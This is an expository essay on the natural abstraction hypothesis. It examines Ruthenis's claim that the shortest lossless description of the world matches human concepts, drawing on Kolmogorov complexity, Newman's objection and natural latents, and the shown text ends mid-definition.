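# Natural abstraction and compression: is the shortest description of the world isomorphic to human concepts?

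## The hypothesis and the terms it uses

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that certain summaries of the physical world are useful to nearly any learner, so people and many other kinds of mind settle on roughly those summaries as their concepts. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), set it out in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021). Another researcher, Thane Ruthenis, made a stronger claim in *Research Agenda* (September 2025). He claimed that the shortest complete description of the world would have the same structure as a set of concepts that people can use, so a good enough compression program would output something people could read.

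### Abstraction

A litre of air at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules. In classical physics, an exact description of that air would list a position and a velocity for each molecule. Calculating the air's pressure on a piston takes only three numbers: the temperature, the volume and the count of molecules. Physicists call this move to a less detailed description coarse-graining. Temperature is an abstraction in the sense used here, a small summary that keeps the information that is relevant elsewhere and drops the rest.

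Collisions explain why so few numbers are enough. If two molecules strike each other at a slightly different angle, they leave on slightly different paths, later collisions magnify the difference, and soon the original positions don't help predict anything. In a closed box with perfectly elastic collisions, the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay constant. Wentworth treats the gas as typical of physical systems, in which chaos and noise destroy most of the detail and whatever survives is the useful summary. One of his examples is a gear, a huge number of jostling atoms that affect the rest of the gearbox only through the gear's angle of rotation. Another is a sled on a slope. Its speed could in principle depend on billions of variables, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets the same speed every time.

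### Wentworth's three claims

Wentworth splits the hypothesis into abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence.

Abstractability is the claim about physics that, for most systems, the information that bears on things far away has far fewer dimensions than the system itself. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth used a water bottle as an example. It contains something like a mole of particles (about 6 × 10^23), yet six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more give the state of the lid.

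Wentworth pictures the world as a web of causes and draws nested shells around a system, so that anything inside a shell can affect the outside only through the shell. "Far away" means many shells out, which is broader than distance in metres. In a world like ours, where things act directly only on their neighbours, the only information that still matters in the limit of great distance is information that passes outward with essentially no loss. Wentworth calls this the telephone theorem. The summary can depend on the direction in which one draws the shells. If a house beams out an episode of *The Simpsons* with a directional antenna, only one cone of air carries the episode.

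Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people already think and talk with, such as trees and cars. Wentworth has stated this claim with varying strength. In 2021 he wrote that the low-dimensional subsystems are "exactly" the objects and categories that people recognise. In the AXRP interview he said that people use the natural abstractions "for the most part", and in a summary titled *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* he wrote that "most human concepts work this way". The weaker version is easier to defend, since a single human concept that is not a natural abstraction would refute the stronger one.

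Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners with different internal designs come to use approximately the same summaries. Some minds may still lack some concepts. Wentworth grants, for example, that people on an island near the equator may never form the concept of snow.

Wentworth bases part of his case on how fast children learn words. An image of a million bits can take 2^1,000,000 different values, and the number of ways to sort all those images into "apple" and "not apple" is 2 raised to that number. A child who had to find the right sorting by brute force would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. Children manage with one or two, so they must start from a much shorter list of candidate concepts, and Wentworth thinks natural abstractions are the obvious candidates. The argument is good evidence that children have strong expectations about what a word can mean, but weaker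 evidence that different kinds of mind converge on the same concepts, because the expectations could come from something peculiar to human brains.

Wentworth expects minds to converge on shared concepts because of how evolution or training selects learners. He thinks those processes favour strategies that still work when the data or the system's own parameters change a little. He does not think good performance alone would make minds converge. His counterexample in the AXRP interview is a system that encrypts its inputs and decrypts its outputs, which could behave optimally while looking like pure noise inside. At the time of the interview, his theorems were about how information spreads, and he had not yet tackled which minds would converge.

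### Description length

In this report, a description is a computer program that prints a given string of digits. For example, the Python program `print("01"*500000)` prints a million binary digits, 01 repeated 500,000 times, and is 18 characters long, or 144 bits at eight bits per character. If a string of the same length records a million tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than one that contains the whole string.

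Most strings can't be compressed much, because there are too few short programs. There are fewer than 2^(n−k) binary programs shorter than n−k bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one in 2^k of the n-bit strings has a program that saves more than k bits. When k is 20, that is fewer than one in a million.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program p that prints x on a fixed machine U:

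K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

The conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it also receives y as input. Let y be the coin tosses and let x be the same tosses with every 0 and 1 swapped. K(x) is still about a million bits, but K(x|y) is tiny because the program only has to swap the digits. In general, K(x|y) measures how much information x contains that y does not.

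No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could, and it were ten thousand bits long. Then a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first string whose K exceeds a million bits. But that string would then have a program little more than ten thousand bits long, which contradicts its K being over a million. Real compression software gives an upper limit on K (the size of the compressed file plus the program that unpacks it), but no general method can determine how far this limit is above the true value. K is also defined only relative to a programming language or machine in which to count the bits, called the reference language, even when an author doesn't mention one.

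Both programs above are lossless descriptions because they reproduce every digit. A lossy description drops some detail. "About half a million ones, in no particular order" is a lossy description of the coin tosses, and a temperature is a lossy description of a gas.

A two-part description keeps all the detail but separates the regularities from the rest. Suppose someone takes the repeated 01 pattern and flips ten thousand of its million digits at random. An efficient program for the result would state the pattern, which takes about a hundred bits, and then list the errors, which takes about 81,000. The pattern is the model, and the list of errors is the remaining detail given the model. Together they are lossless, while the model alone is lossy. The model contains nearly everything a person would care to know about the string, even though nearly all the bits are used to list the errors.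 Human concepts seem to belong in the model, since nobody has a word for one particular set of random errors.

### The compression claim

Ruthenis works on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what goal-directed systems are. He does not think researchers are on track to solve alignment, because too much of the work has to happen in sequence and too few people can do it. *Research Agenda* instead proposes building a world-model, a store of knowledge about how the world works, with no agent attached that could act on it. He wants it to contain enough knowledge to yield methods for interpreting neural networks, uploading minds, raising adult intelligence or solving alignment. He also wants the model to be readable. Interpreting it should be like understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, and should not require solving major problems in philosophy. He optimistically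 estimated that the work could take three to five years, and offered bounties of $5 to $100 for finding flaws that changed his mind.

Compression is the proposed way to find such a model. The shortest description is a more definite target for an algorithm than "whatever people find readable", which depends on the reader. Ruthenis claims that the layered structure he wants "happens to also be the lowest-description-length way to losslessly represent the universe". He concludes that compressing enough varied data hard enough will produce an output isomorphic to a well-structured world-model, which loosely means that the two have the same parts in the same relations. Two days later, in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2*, he wrote of the universe's "minimal representation" and "the corresponding well-structured world-model" with only a slash between them. His wording in *Synthesizing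 Standalone World-Models, Part 4* is a little softer. There he says that aiming for a low description length would "recover" a well-structured representation, and he doesn't mention the lowest.

The compression claim is that the shortest lossless description of the world is isomorphic to a structure made of human-usable abstractions, which are concepts a person can hold in working memory, reason with and combine with others.

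The compression claim is stronger than Wentworth's hypothesis, which is about what minds learn. Minds have limited memory and time and can't follow 10^22 molecules, so people and machines would have reason to use temperature whatever the shortest description of the gas looked like. The compression claim is about that shortest description, an ideal object that no mind contains. Since K is uncomputable, there is no general procedure for certifying that a candidate is the shortest. The shortest description is also lossless, so it has to account for every molecule, while the summaries in Wentworth's hypothesis may leave molecules out. Every person and AI system could therefore converge on temperature even if the shortest program for the gas contained nothing that corresponds to it.

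Calling the compression claim "stronger" does not mean that it implies the hypothesis, because a limited learner might not find human-like concepts even if the shortest description were full of them. Wentworth bases the hypothesis on how evolution and training select minds, while Ruthenis bases the compression claim on brevity alone. Brevity would probably rule out Wentworth's encrypting system, since the cipher and its key add bits to the description, but a further argument is needed to show that a person could understand what remains.

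It is also somewhat unclear which object the claim is about. In the comments on *Part 4*, a reader asked why Ruthenis used the K of the world's entire low-level history instead of a statistic that leaves out the uniform noise (roughly, the model half of a two-part description). Ruthenis answered that K was just his default and that the alternative seemed acceptable. For the string with ten thousand errors, K is about 81,000 bits and the alternative is about a hundred.

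### Three doubts from the replies

A long reply to the agenda identified most of the difficulties with the claim. The commenter granted that the universe has some structure, S, that makes human abstractions useful, but insisted that S and those abstractions are different things.

If people find "tree" and "temperature" useful because of S, we still can't infer from those concepts what the shortest program for the universe is like. The commenter suggested charitably that Ruthenis may mean that any short description of the universe is isomorphic to S, and that human concepts should therefore help people understand that description. This reading is more careful, but it needs a separate argument that short descriptions are isomorphic to S.

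The commenter also thought the claim was a tautology. Ruthenis proposes to measure description length in a language people can already read, such as Python. Human abstractions would then be built into the measure, so finding them in the result would be less of a discovery. Unlike the complaint about the missing step, this objection allows for the claim to be true, but the claim would no longer be about the world.

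Even a compressor that recovered S perfectly might not recover human concepts, and those concepts could still be hard to specify. For example, in a cool room a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, because metal draws heat out of the hand faster. In ordinary use, "cold" mixes an object's temperature with the rate at which it takes heat from skin. The word is useful because of how heat behaves, but a description of the spoons that included temperature and heat flow would still lack "cold" unless it also included the hand touching them.

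## The argument from compression to human concepts

Ruthenis's argument for the compression claim starts from how people understand things and ends with a prediction about what a compressor would output. It can be stated as four premises, though he divides it differently in *Research Agenda*.

1. People understand their own world-models in chunks, and each chunk is simple for someone who already understands the earlier ones.
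2. This works only because the world itself is well-abstracting, which means that the low-level parts of a system are nearly independent of one another given its high-level state.
3. A hierarchy that states shared information once, at the level where the parts share it, is also the shortest lossless description of the world.
4. So a strong compressor with enough varied data will output something isomorphic to a world-model that people can read.

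Working memory holds only a handful of items, yet people can understand the human body and the economy. Ruthenis explains this by chunking. A biology student learns what a cell is, then learns tissues as arrangements of cells and organs as arrangements of tissues. People also reason from larger chunks to smaller ones. To guess how a geopolitical crisis will affect a friend's job, someone can think about the economy, then the friend's company, then the friend's position there, and ignore every other company. Ruthenis calls such steps "locally simple" because each is simple given the steps before it.

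### Whether people can read their own knowledge

One commenter on the agenda thought people plainly can't read their own world-models. Most people can't say how they ride a bicycle or touch-type. If right-handed people could read off what they know about using their right hand, they should find it much easier than they do to perform the same tasks with the left. People with normal sight can see a face but need long practice to paint one. Native speakers produce grammatical sentences and notice mistakes, but they usually have to learn the rules from teachers.

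Ruthenis replied that every concept a person consciously uses is readable knowledge. People can retrieve "cat", "tree" and "grammar", understand them and reason with them. He conceded that people have to reverse-engineer their instincts, and that they can't break most concepts down into basic mathematical operations. But he thought the readable part was vast, since it includes everything that science and technology have produced.

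The commenter didn't accept science as a fair test. Scientists can build on each other's work only if they can explain it, so the steps that enter the shared body of science are the ones people can read. A step inside one scientist's head may be quite opaque, and the commenter's example was research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. The commenter also guessed that readability would set a model back by about "4 GPTs", meaning four generations of OpenAI's GPT language models. On that guess, a world-model extracted from GPT-10 that was as readable as a person's own would be about as useful as GPT-6. Both models were hypothetical at the time, and the commenter stressed that this was a wild guess, so it indicates only how much of a skilled person's knowledge the commenter thinks is unreadable.

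The two sides are mostly describing different parts of the same mind. Ruthenis only needs people to have a large body of readable knowledge that works, which they clearly do, to infer something about the world from human understanding. His conclusion requires more, because a lossless description of the world must also cover cyclists and native speakers, including whatever their brains do when they balance or talk. If the shortest description of those skills were as opaque as the skills are to the people who have them, part of the full description would be unreadable.

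Grammar partly supports Ruthenis's view. Linguists have written down many rules that native speakers follow without noticing, so knowledge that people can't inspect in themselves can still be made readable with enough work. Ruthenis also sets a lower bar in a footnote, where he counts a world-model as "symbolic enough" if people understand it as well as they understand their own, though he expects them to be able to understand all of it eventually. When a reader suggested that a dense, non-symbolic model might be enough if another system could translate it, Ruthenis proposed asking for an explanation, then for an explanation of that explanation, until only symbols remained. This would work if each explanation were simpler than the last, but nobody has shown that for research taste.

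### From human understanding to the structure of the world

Chunking would be useless in some worlds. In a record of a million coin tosses, the first thousand tosses don't help anyone understand the next thousand, and no summary of the whole makes a single toss easier to predict. Because chunking works well for people in the actual world, Ruthenis concludes that the world has the structure chunking needs "at the ground-true level", regardless of who observes it.

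He also describes the structure as high-level information that all the low-level parts carry. A thermometer gives the same reading in any corner of a closed box of air at equilibrium, so each corner carries information about the temperature. Someone who already knows the temperature and density can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one corner by examining those in another. This matters for the argument because it replaces a question about human psychology, namely what people can read, with a question about what the parts of the data have in common, which an algorithm could try to answer.

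The inference is reasonable for subjects people have understood, but those subjects aren't a random sample. Researchers spend their time where they make progress, and textbooks contain what their authors managed to explain. If only some parts of the world abstracted well, the textbooks might look much the same.

Success with chunks is also evidence about lossy descriptions. A surgeon can treat a liver without knowing the path of any molecule in it, so a small summary is enough for surgery. But this provides very little evidence about the shortest way to record every molecule. The argument therefore needs Premise 3, that the hierarchy is also the shortest lossless description.

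### Stating shared information once

Suppose three records of 100 bits each begin with the same 60 bits, and their other 40 bits are random and unrelated. Written out separately, the records take 3 × 100 = 300 bits. Stating the shared part once reduces this to 60 + 3 × 40 = 180 bits. Programmers call this principle "don't repeat yourself", and Ruthenis wants it to hold at every level, so that no bit of information appears in more than one place.

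The general rule comes from information theory. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits that an ideal code needs to state the value of a random quantity X. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits that X and Y have in common. Then

H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − I(X;Y) ≤ H(X) + H(Y)

because mutual information is never negative. For two of the records, this gives 100 + 100 − 60 = 140 bits. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 4* prints the inequality the wrong way round, with the joint entropy larger than the sum. This seems to be a slip, since the sentence next to it correctly says that separate descriptions count the shared information twice.

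Information shared by only some of the records can also be stored once. If the first two records share another 20 bits, the total length falls to 60 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 40 = 160 bits. Ruthenis turned this into a procedure in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*. For every subset of the variables, the procedure defines a new variable that holds whatever all the members of the subset have in common. If a larger subset shares some of that information too, the procedure removes it from the smaller subset's variable. It then deletes any empty variables. The remaining variables form a hierarchy, with the most widely shared information at the top.

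His example is a toy shop's list of products. The top level describes what all products have in common, and the next level describes what all toys have in common. Below that, toy cars and construction toys each have their own description, and a Lego car falls under both. In the three records, the 60 bits could stand for "toy" and the additional 20 for "toy car".

But those 20 bits don't mean "toy car" by themselves, because they encode only how toy cars differ from toys in general. Ruthenis calls such pieces "correction terms" and says they may have no clear meaning until someone adds back the information above them. So even in the best case, the pieces of the short description are only ingredients of human-usable abstractions. Combining them is simple, so this is a minor difficulty for his claim.

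Instructions also take up bits, which entropy does not include. The 120 bits saved in the three-record example are enough for only 15 characters of Python. If a thousand records shared the same 60 bits, the saving would be 59,940 bits and the length of the instructions would hardly matter. Stating a shared part separately therefore shortens the full description only if that part recurs often enough.

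The shared part is also very easy to separate in this example, because the same bits are in the same place in every record. Ruthenis acknowledges that his procedure assumes deterministic functions can split the variables this way. He thinks the assumption is largely built into the idea of a well-structured world-model, and that the split would be approximate in practice.

Noise can prevent the information two records share from being separated cleanly. Suppose the second of two 100-bit records is a copy of the first in which each bit had an 11% chance of flipping. The records have about 50 bits of mutual information, so the pair has an entropy of about 150 bits. But those 50 bits can't be extracted as a shared block. Any first record could have come with any second record, so no quantity that varies can be computed with certainty both from the first record alone and from the second alone.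 The simplest way to reach 150 bits is to write out one record in full and then encode the differences.

A person might prefer to think of both records as imperfect copies of a lost original, with about 6% of the bits wrong in each. The obvious code for that description uses 100 bits for the original and about 32 for each list of errors, or 164 in total. With three such copies, it uses about 196 bits, against a minimum of about 191. The gap keeps shrinking as the number of copies grows, but it never quite closes. This result is fairly favorable to Ruthenis, since with plentiful data the concept of an original adds almost nothing to the length, but he claimed more than that such a description is almost the shortest.

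Shared information can also move around. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* opens with a glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid in Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which each cell switches on or off according to its neighbours. No fixed set of cells carries the glider. Suppose the 60-bit block starts at a different point in each of the three records. There are 41 possible starting points, so stating one takes about 5.4 bits, and the total rises from 180 to about 196, still well below 300. If the 60 bits were instead scattered over arbitrary positions, different in each record, stating those positions would take about 93 bits per record, and printing the records whole would take fewer bits overall. Shared information therefore shortens a description only when its location can be stated in few bits.

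Ruthenis himself raises the most serious problem for premise 3. Many concepts describe a combination of parts and can't be found in any single part. You can't tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, but you can tell from the shape of the skull. Information theorists call information synergistic when it appears only in the combination. The simplest example is a pair of fair coins, where you have to see both to know whether they match. The pair has an entropy of two bits, but the hierarchy uses three bits if it contains a variable for "match" as well as one for each coin.

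Ruthenis can't easily leave such variables out, because he proposes that every abstraction is a function of the synergistic information in its lower-level pieces. When a reader suggested ignoring synergy, he answered that it was too large a feature of reality to ignore. He lists the extra bit as an "unsolved fatal problem/small inconvenience". His tentative solution is to include the model itself, such as the laws that govern a system, in what must be described. This would increase the total to account for, so the extra bit might not be double counting. He warns that this idea is new and may be flawed.

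The same reader also proposed recording "match" as a consequence of the two coins, and Ruthenis thought this could work. This removes the extra bit, since a program that has the coins can calculate whether they match with a few characters of code. But a program that only has to print the coins doesn't need those characters, so the shortest description would still leave the concept out. The same problem could arise for the whole world if simple physical laws and a starting state are enough to generate it.

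### From the shortest description to a readable output

Ruthenis argues that a compressor would find the hierarchy, using the example of the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. He says a program that stored the Pile in the least possible disk space would have to exploit the abstract regularities in the text, so it would have to discover them.

It's hard to dispute that each large regularity a compressor misses makes its output longer. But the shortest description of a collection of text differs from the shortest description of the world. The description of the text has to reproduce every spelling mistake in the collection, and it covers kidneys only as far as people have written about them.

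A commenter raised the related worry that only an agent that wants something can decide which facts are worth including. People could learn endless facts about wrinkly shirts, such as whether the wrinkles in a wool shirt depend on the sheep's diet. Ruthenis answered that the people who build the model can choose its data, and that a world-model needn't store everything it can produce, much as a person can imagine a triangular lightbulb without remembering one. The second point is a good answer for facts that follow from what the model already contains. But the choice of data still matters, and on Ruthenis's answer, people with purposes would make it.

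A reader of *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* objected that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Ruthenis replied that he needed an algorithm only for objects with a particular structure, which the algorithm could exploit. This is a fair response to a theorem about all strings. But the structure he has in mind is the hierarchy of shared information, so the response is only as strong as the case for that hierarchy.

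Nobody has built the compressor yet. The procedure in *Part 1* examines every subset of the variables, and 100 variables have about 10^30 subsets, so Ruthenis expects a practical version to rely on heuristics. The moving glider creates a further problem. The compressor needs many samples in which an abstraction occupies the same variables in order to learn it, but lining up those samples requires already knowing which abstraction to look for. In *Research Agenda* Ruthenis wrote that he had only preliminary ideas for assembling suitable datasets.

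Size alone wouldn't make the output unreadable. One commenter doubted that a model could be both powerful and easy to interpret, citing a theorem by the AI researcher Shane Legg that the commenter took to mean more capable predictors must be more complex. Ruthenis pointed to Wikipedia, which nobody could hold in mind all at once but which people use easily because they look up one article at a time. The example shows that something very complex can still be readable, but not that compression produces readable things, since Wikipedia's editors write for human readers and don't try to save bits.

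### Two readings of the conclusion

The long reply to the agenda distinguished S, the structure that makes human concepts useful, from the concepts themselves. The distinction matters in the example of the three records, where S is the repetition of 60 bits. Suppose someone notices only that the records all start with the same ten digits, and uses this to recognise new records of the same kind. This trick works because of S, but the 180-bit description has no separate part for those ten digits, and nobody could work out from the trick that the shared block is 60 bits long.

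If Ruthenis means that human concepts themselves appear in the shortest description, his conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that the concepts are useful. He would need a stronger version of premise 3, in which the units of the shortest hierarchy are the categories people already use. Chunking can't establish this, because people could learn many different sets of chunks in small steps.

On the critic's more charitable reading, the short description is isomorphic to S and human concepts only help people understand it, much as the person with the ten-digit trick could easily learn about the 60-bit block. Human concepts then needn't appear in the description, and the argument depends mostly on premise 4, the prediction about the compressor's output. Whichever short program the compressor finds would need parts that correspond to those of S and that people can learn in small steps. The critic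 doubted this as well, because some short programs behave chaotically.

Even the three records have more than one short description. A program could print the first record in full, then build each of the others from the first 60 bits of that record and 40 new bits. This takes 100 + 40 + 40 = 180 bits, the same as before, except perhaps for a small difference in the instructions. This program never lists the shared block separately. A few lines of code could convert either description into the other, so whether both are isomorphic to S depends on what "isomorphic" means.

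## What it means for two descriptions to be isomorphic

Two mathematical structures are isomorphic when their elements can be paired one to one in a way that preserves the relations among them. *Research Agenda* uses the word without specifying how it applies to descriptions of the world. It could mean that two descriptions have the same abstract structure, that a short program converts each into the other, or that the parts of one correspond to the parts of the other. On the first reading, the compression claim is nearly empty. On the second, it is either true of almost any complete description or false, depending on what is compared. Only the third would tell us much about what a compressor finds.

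### The same abstract structure

The mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, explained sameness of structure with a map of acquaintances. The map has a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two people who know each other. It has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people. If Ann knows Bob, Bob knows Carol, Carol knows Dan, Dan knows Ann, and no other pair know each other, the structure is a ring of four.

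Newman was criticising Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know the structure of the unperceived world but nothing else about it. Newman replied that this would be almost no knowledge, because any collection with the right number of members has any structure you like under some relation. If we name four grains of sand Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan, and call two grains "linked" when the people with those names know each other, the grains form a ring of four. The same method could arrange them in a chain or a star. So saying that the world has structure W under some relation conveys only how many things there are. *Is Structure Not Enough* restates the argument and points out that this number would be the only thing left to discover by observation.

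Ruling out made-up relations like "linked" doesn't help Russell's defender much. Newman called such relations fictitious, meaning that their only property is that they hold between the things they hold between, like a bare list of pairs. Once the things have names, other relations can connect them in the same pattern. In Newman's example, four events are named a, α, β and γ. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" connects a to each of the other three and makes no other connections, so it produces a star without being a bare list. Russell's defender would then have to insist on an *important* relation, but Newman saw no way to judge importance when all we know about relations is which things they connect.

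The compression claim has the same problem if "isomorphic" means only "has the same abstract structure". Suppose that human knowledge is a network of ten thousand concepts, connected by relations such as "is made of". Anyone can cut a program of a million characters into ten thousand pieces, and some set of relations between those pieces will have exactly the structure of the network. This is true even if the program only prints coin tosses. In Newman's argument, the number of things still had to be discovered, but here whoever cuts the program also chooses the number of pieces.

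The remedy is to fix the relations on both sides in advance. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. If Russell meant only that some suitable relations exist, his claim is just about how many things there are. If he meant that we know the structure of the relations the objects actually have, his claim is far from trivial. For a program, the fixed relation might be that one part uses the result of another. A match would then be a real finding, but still a weak one, because a company's chart of managers and a program's chart of functions could both be trees with three branches at every node even if the functions had nothing to do with the managers. To rule out such coincidences, we have to compare what the parts contain as well as how they are connected.

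### Interconvertible descriptions

Two descriptions p and q are interconvertible when short programs turn each into the other, so that K(p|q) and K(q|p) are both small. Newman's trick doesn't work here, because the conversion program would have to include any arbitrary pairing, which would make it longer. But the test is weak, because nearly all efficient descriptions of the same data pass it.

Let x be the data and p a shortest program that prints x. Getting from p to x is easy, since a computer only has to run p. To get from x back to p, it needs one more piece of information, the number K(x). It then runs every program of that length in parallel, one step each, then two steps each, and so on. The first to halt after printing x is a shortest program. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, uses this search to prove that a shortest program contains the same information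 as x and K(x) together, up to a fixed number of bits. Writing down K(x) takes about log₂ K(x) bits, so roughly

K(p|x) ≤ log₂ K(x) + a constant.

If K(x) is a million bits, the logarithm is about 20. If K(x) is 10^100 bits, it is about 332.

In general, this extra information cannot be avoided. Bauwens, Makhlin and colleagues (2013), in *Short lists with short programs in short time*, cite a proof that for infinitely many strings x, a computer given x still needs nearly log₂ |x| more bits to determine the length of the shortest program for x, where |x| is the length of x. They also show that a computer can use x alone to compute a list of |x|² programs for x, at least one of which is at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest. For a string of a million bits, the list has 10^12 entries, so about 40 bits are enough to identify such a program.

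The search finds whichever shortest program halts first, but x may have several. Bédard's notes also contain a result that limits their number. On a machine where no valid program is the beginning of another, each program that prints x can be given a weight of 2^(−length). These weights add up to at most c × 2^(−K(x)), where c is the same for every x. Each shortest program has a weight of 2^(−K(x)), so there can be at most c of them. If p and q are both shortest programs for x, a computer can turn p into q by running p to get x, measuring p's length to get K(x), and repeating the search until it reaches q. The only extra information required is q's position in the order in which the search finds the shortest programs, which takes at most about log₂ c bits however large x is.

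A real compressor would probably miss the shortest program, but this hardly matters. By the same count, at most c × 2^d programs for x are exactly d bits longer than the shortest, so specifying one of them takes about d bits, plus a few more to state its length. If the compressor's output is 1,000 bits longer than the shortest program, each can still be converted into the other by a program of not much more than 1,000 bits.

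This argument holds whatever the programs' internal structure. One could be a tidy hierarchy of concepts and the other completely opaque, and they would still be interconvertible. The raw data x and its shortest program are interconvertible too, since each can be computed from the other with a few extra bits. If "isomorphic" meant "interconvertible", the data that Ruthenis wants to feed into the compressor would already be isomorphic to the output, and the compressor would be unnecessary.

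An encrypted file shows what this test misses. Suppose someone encrypts the text of an encyclopedia with a cipher that makes every bit of the result depend on every bit of the text, then attaches the 256-bit key and the decryption program. The encrypted file and the text now contain the same information, apart from the key and a few pages of code. A reader can find out what a kidney does by opening the text at K, but no section of the encrypted file is about kidneys, so the reader would have to decrypt the whole file and read the text.

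Requiring the description to be short would probably rule out the cipher, as with Wentworth's encrypting system. The example shows only that two descriptions can contain the same information without making it equally accessible, so proving that they can be converted into each other doesn't prove that both are readable.

If we have a short program that converts a description into a readable one, we can run it and read the result. But this requires a readable description to convert into, and anyone defending the compression claim has to show, among other things, that a readable description exists that is also complete and nearly as short as possible. The conversion could also take far too long, since K measures only the length of a program and not its running time. If K(x) were only 1,000 bits, the search above would have to run up to 2^1000 programs, or about 10^301.

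*Research Agenda* relies on a related fact about programming languages. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in any other, given an interpreter whose length depends on the two languages but not on the program. Ruthenis infers that translating the compressor's output into a language people can read would add only a fixed amount to its length. This is right about length, but the translation this fact guarantees is just the interpreter followed by the original program, so an opaque program would remain as hard to understand as before.

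### Human concepts and the complete history

So far both descriptions have been lossless. If the "well-structured world-model" is also lossless, containing every concept and all the remaining detail, then by the argument above it is interconvertible with the shortest program as long as it isn't too wasteful. This is true however good or bad its concepts are.

We could instead compare the shortest program with human concepts on their own. Let D be the shortest lossless description of the world's history, and let H be a file that defines every concept people use.

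D can't be recovered from H. Definitions of temperature and volume don't specify where each molecule in a litre of air is, so K(D|H) should be nearly as large as K(D). If very simple laws and a very simple starting state generate the whole history, however, K(D) is itself small, so K(D|H) would be small even if H were empty or unrelated to D.

H can be recovered from D, but for the uninteresting reason that a complete history of the world includes human brains and every dictionary and textbook. A program can run D to produce the history, go to a particular place and time, and read what is written there. Specifying one cubic millimetre during one second takes only about 360 bits, since the observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres and is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. The program also needs instructions for turning the positions of particles into letters, and perhaps a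 list of addresses if no single library has all of H. All of this is tiny compared with H, so K(H|D) is small.

The same method would recover anything anyone ever wrote down. For example, publishers have printed books of random digits. A million random digits contain about 3.3 million bits, and a program that starts from nothing needs about that many to print them, while a program given D needs only the address of a copy. Nobody would conclude that those digits are part of the deep structure of the world. Astrology, discarded theories of heat, and the concepts of any aliens who kept records can be recovered in the same way.

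A small K(H|D) therefore shows that people exist and left records in the world that D describes. It would be small even if nothing in the text of D corresponded to "temperature" or "tree", because the concepts would appear only in the program's output, as ink on the pages of a simulated book. Ruthenis needs these concepts, or something close to them, to be in the program itself.

### The same parts

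The compression claim is informative only in the remaining sense, that the two descriptions have the same parts. Two descriptions have the same parts if we can divide each into components and pair them so that a short program turns each component into its partner without using the rest of either description. The components must also fit together in the same way in both descriptions.

Ruthenis seems to have something like this in mind. He expects a person to be able to pick any part of the compressor's output, trace the terms in its definition back to simpler ones, and then work forward, learning new terms. A person couldn't do this with the encrypted encyclopedia, even though it has exactly the right information.

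A reader can divide a program anywhere, so we need a reason to prefer one division to another. Newman used the London Underground to explain what it means for matter to consist of atoms. The best way to describe the Underground is to give the layout of each station separately, and then a map that shows each station as a single dot. The stations are natural parts because this two-stage description gives such a good idea of the whole. He admitted that no sharp line separates systems that have such parts from systems that don't.

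The two 180-bit programs for the three records are an easy case. One stores the shared block separately, and the other copies it from the first record. The copying instruction marks where the shared block ends, so we can split the first record there, and both programs then have one block of 60 bits and three of 40. If we instead count the first record as a single part, the programs don't match, because one has a 60-bit part where the other has a 100-bit part.

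Other programs can't be matched by dividing them into smaller parts. Let a and b be unrelated random strings of 100 bits each, and let c have a 1 wherever a and b differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Suppose the data consist of all three strings. Any two determine the third, so a program needs to store only two, which takes 200 bits plus a short instruction. The program can store a and b, a and c, or b and c. These three versions are the same length to within a few characters, and each can be converted into the others. But in the program that stores a and c, no single part corresponds to b, because neither a nor c alone contains any information about b. Physicists have a similar choice with mass, volume and density, since any two determine the third. If someone thinks in terms of mass and volume, an equally short description could store mass and density instead.

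Models can agree on every testable prediction and still be radically different inside (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). The philosopher W. V. Quine made this problem famous. *Natural Latents* studies it with two imaginary agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about what they can observe but may explain the observations with different hidden variables. For two distant portions of a gas at equilibrium, Alice might use the temperature, while Bob could use the exact state of every molecule in the first portion. Bob's choice is clumsy but allowed, because knowing everything about the first portion accounts for whatever the two have in common.

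Preferring shorter descriptions rules out some of Quine's alternatives, such as models with unnecessary parts. But storing a and b is as short as storing a and c, so two descriptions can be equally short without having matching parts. Guaranteeing a match requires further conditions on the data, and Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem of this kind for hidden variables like Alice's and Bob's.

Requiring exactly one component for each concept would be too strict. Even in Ruthenis's toy shop, the concept "toy car" is split between two components. It seems fair to let a concept correspond to a group of components, as long as the group is small. If the group could be the entire description, a program could find "toy car" by going to the address of a toy catalogue, and every concept ever written down would count as having a match.

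The conversion program also has to be much shorter than the concept's definition. If the definition takes 200 bits, a 300-bit program could contain it and print it while ignoring the input, so any component would seem to match. The test is therefore hard to apply to a single simple concept. It is more informative for a large body of connected concepts, such as those of chemistry, because their combined definitions are far too long for a short program to contain.

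## When parts of two short descriptions must match

Equally short descriptions can divide the same information differently, as with the strings a, b and c, any two of which determine the third. But some parts must match, including a kind that Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent. A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations, such as the bias of a die.

### Mediation and redundancy

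Suppose the data come in parts X₁, X₂ and so on, such as the exact states of several separated chunks of gas in a container at equilibrium. A latent Λ is natural over those parts if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: the parts are independent of one another given Λ.
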